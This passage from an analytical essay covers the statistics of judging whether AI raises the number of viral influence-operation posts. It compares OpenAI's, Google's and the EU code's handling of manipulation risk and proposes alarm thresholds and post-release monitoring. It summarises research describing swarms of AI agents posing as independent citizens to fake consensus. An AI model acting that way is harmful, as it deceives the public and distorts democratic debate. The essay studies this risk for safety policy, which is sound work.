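The usual test assumes that AI has no effect, and a small study will nearly always fail to reject that assumption. A safety decision can reverse the burden of proof. The evaluator sets the largest tolerable ratio, such as 2, and treats the model as safe on this measure only if the whole interval lies below it.

A study of 12,000 posts would rule out a doubling if it found one exceedance or none, and would show an increase if it found at least eight. Two to seven would leave the question open, which would happen 79% of the time if AI had no effect. A study of 50,000 posts, with 12.5 exceedances expected, would rule out a doubling if it found 15 or fewer. It would have about an 81% chance of doing so if AI had no effect.

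Developers already reason this way about some other risks. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under the same rule, the study of 12,000 posts would not be enough evidence to treat a model as below the threshold.

The tolerable ratio should apply to the total number of exceedances. If society can tolerate a doubling and AI multiplies output by 2.4, as at DC Weekly, the rate per AI-written post can be at most 2/2.4, or 0.83, times the rate per human-written post. The model would then fail even if its posts did as well as human-written ones.

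### Weighing a false alarm against a missed rise

Demanding proof of safety is sensible when a missed rise would be much worse than an unnecessary restriction. Let F be the cost of restricting a model that has no dangerous effect and L the loss from failing to restrict one that does. Restriction has the lower expected cost when the probability of a dangerous effect is above

F / (F + L).

If L is nine times F, the cut-off is 10%. If the dangerous effect is a doubling, the analyst whose prior had an r of 3 would restrict the model, because that analyst's probability of a doubling is 90%. The other three would not. If L is 49 times F, the cut-off falls to 2%, and only the analyst with a firm prior at 1 would not restrict it.

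F depends on the measure. Refusing all political writing would inconvenience many legitimate users, but keeping records that let investigators trace a campaign has little effect on them. Evidence too weak to justify withholding a model can therefore still justify a measure that burdens users less. L should include only the harm that the measure would prevent, which may be small if operators can switch to a free model that works nearly as well.

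The rule is unreliable if its inputs are, and L is at least as hard to estimate as the effect itself because it is an average over rare and very large harms. An evaluator can avoid false precision by reporting the cut-off at which the decision would change and letting policymakers judge whether they are above or below it.

### Counting exceedances after release

Release produces far more posts than any experiment, so a decision can change as exceedances accumulate. Suppose investigators can track 12,000 AI-assisted posts a month and expect three of them to be exceedances. If they raised an alarm in any month with eight or more, they would have a 13% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

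A cumulative score works better:

2^X × e^(−E).

X is the number of exceedances so far, and E is the number expected so far without AI. The score is how many times more probable the data are if AI doubles the rate than if it has no effect. Investigators raise the alarm when the score reaches 20. If AI has no effect, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often they check.

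The alarm goes off if there have been nine exceedances after one month, or 22 after four. If AI doubled the rate from the start, the alarm would go off after three or four months on average. But the score falls while AI has no effect, so if AI began to double the rate only after a year, the alarm would take roughly another year to go off. Investigators should therefore restart the score with each major new model or tactic.

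The expected count must come from comparison posts in the same months. If the baseline predates a 30% fall in widely reshared posts, like the one on Facebook in late 2020, a true doubling would appear as a ratio of 1.4.

Monitoring also detects harm only after it has begun. If α is 1.4, about one exceedance in 631 is at least 100 times the threshold size. At the doubled rate of 72 exceedances a year, there is an 11% chance that at least one in a year is that large, and it could come in the first week.

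### OpenAI's treatment of persuasion

OpenAI used to test its models for persuasion before release. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's process for handling severe risks, originally had a "Critical" level for persuasion. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model would reach this level if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. This very high bar concerns the effect on each person reached, so a model could greatly increase the reach of influence operations without coming near it.

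OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its criteria. It now handles persuasion through rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

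The case for removing persuasion from the framework is reasonable, because tests of a model before release cannot show how far its posts will spread. Mowshowitz accepts that persuasion partly calls for a response from society but opposes removing it. The framework also has research categories for risks that do not yet meet the criteria, such as long-range autonomy, and persuasion could have been placed there. Leaving out a risk partly because it is hard to measure weakens the incentive to learn how to measure it.

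The framework's tracked categories have not changed since. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI promised to revise the framework, but the changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security.

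Persuasion has partly returned because of legal requirements. The Frontier Governance Framework, which sets out how OpenAI meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and gives influence operations as an example. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing models beforehand. That argument would be stronger if the company said what monitoring result would lead it to act.

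### Google's capability level and the EU code

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets a capability level for harmful manipulation, also labelled exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" when interacting with people in certain high-stakes settings, so that additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably be expected. Google defines the additional harm relative to a baseline without generative AI, but gives no number for "substantially" or "severe".

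The wording also fits chatbots better than posts. Someone who reads an AI-written tweet is not interacting with the model, so it is unclear whether a model that doubled the exceedance rate would reach the level. Google DeepMind's own experiments also focus on conversations, measuring people's attitudes and behaviour after they talked to an AI that was or was not explicitly instructed to steer them.

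Google recommends only moderate security for models at this level, reasoning that the harm would develop slowly and that society can defend itself. It also considers whether other public models offer the same capability with weaker safeguards, since releasing its own model would then add less risk.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that companies must always assess under the code, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires companies to describe and justify their criteria for an acceptable risk, including any risk tiers and the safeguards each tier would require. They must also keep monitoring a model after release. The code leaves companies to choose their own figure for acceptable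 manipulation risk.

At a July 2026 meeting with the code's signatories, the EU AI Office presented ways to assess systemic risk with data on how people use models, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Exceedance counts would be a natural addition to this data, but AI companies would need view counts from the platforms to calculate them.

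None of these frameworks sets a measurable threshold for influence operations. One possible threshold is a doubling, compared with the best freely available model, in the number of posts above 100,000 views that an operator can produce on a fixed budget. A company would have to add extra safeguards unless a study ruled out an increase that large. The numbers are open to argument, but an outsider could check whether a company had met the requirement.

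### Is the danger overstated?

Thresholds are lacking partly because researchers disagree about how large the danger is. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023) argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. Misinformation was already plentiful, they wrote, and most people see little of it because demand limits its spread. Better quality would add little when crude fakes already satisfy the people who want them, and personalised messages still have to reach their targets and persuade them.

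Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues expect a different kind of operation in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026). Groups of AI agents with lasting identities and memories would enter communities, coordinate with one another, and adjust their messages based on how people respond. By posing as many independent citizens, the agents could make a fringe opinion look like a consensus.

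Neither paper makes its predictions in terms of exceedances, but their arguments imply different results.

| Quantity | If Simon, Altay and Mercier are right | If Schroeder and colleagues are right |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | Rises, but the extra posts find few readers | Rises, across many personas that seem unconnected |
| Exceedance rate per post | Stays the same or falls | Rises if agents learn what spreads and promote each other's posts |
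| Tail | Keeps its shape, since demand and large accounts still decide what spreads | May become heavier if agents concentrate on messages that are already succeeding |

Suppose an operation goes from 12,000 posts a month to 120,000. If demand is the only limit, it will still have about three exceedances a month, and the rate ratio will be 0.1. If the extra posts do as well as the old ones, it will have about 30. If the agents also double the rate, it will have about 60. Chance alone would rarely make these outcomes hard to tell apart, although posts from one operation are not independent. The total number of exceedances tests the two views better than the ratio does, because a ratio of 1.0 could be read as support for the sceptics even though it would mean ten times as many exceedances here.

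A heavier tail is the least certain prediction, because the agents would have few viral posts to learn from. They can learn faster from ordinary likes and replies, but what earns a few more likes may not produce a huge cascade.

The record so far fits the sceptics' view better for posts that seek a mass audience. None of the 19 operations that OpenAI rated got past Category Four, though 19 is too few to rule out a doubling. The record is much weaker evidence about swarms, because most of those operations used AI to write text for people to post. The argument from demand also applies less well to a persona that joins a group and talks to its members about subjects they already care about. A false consensus could do harm even if no post passed the threshold, so testing the swarm hypothesis also requires surveys of what people in the targeted communities believe and how many others they think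 agree with them.
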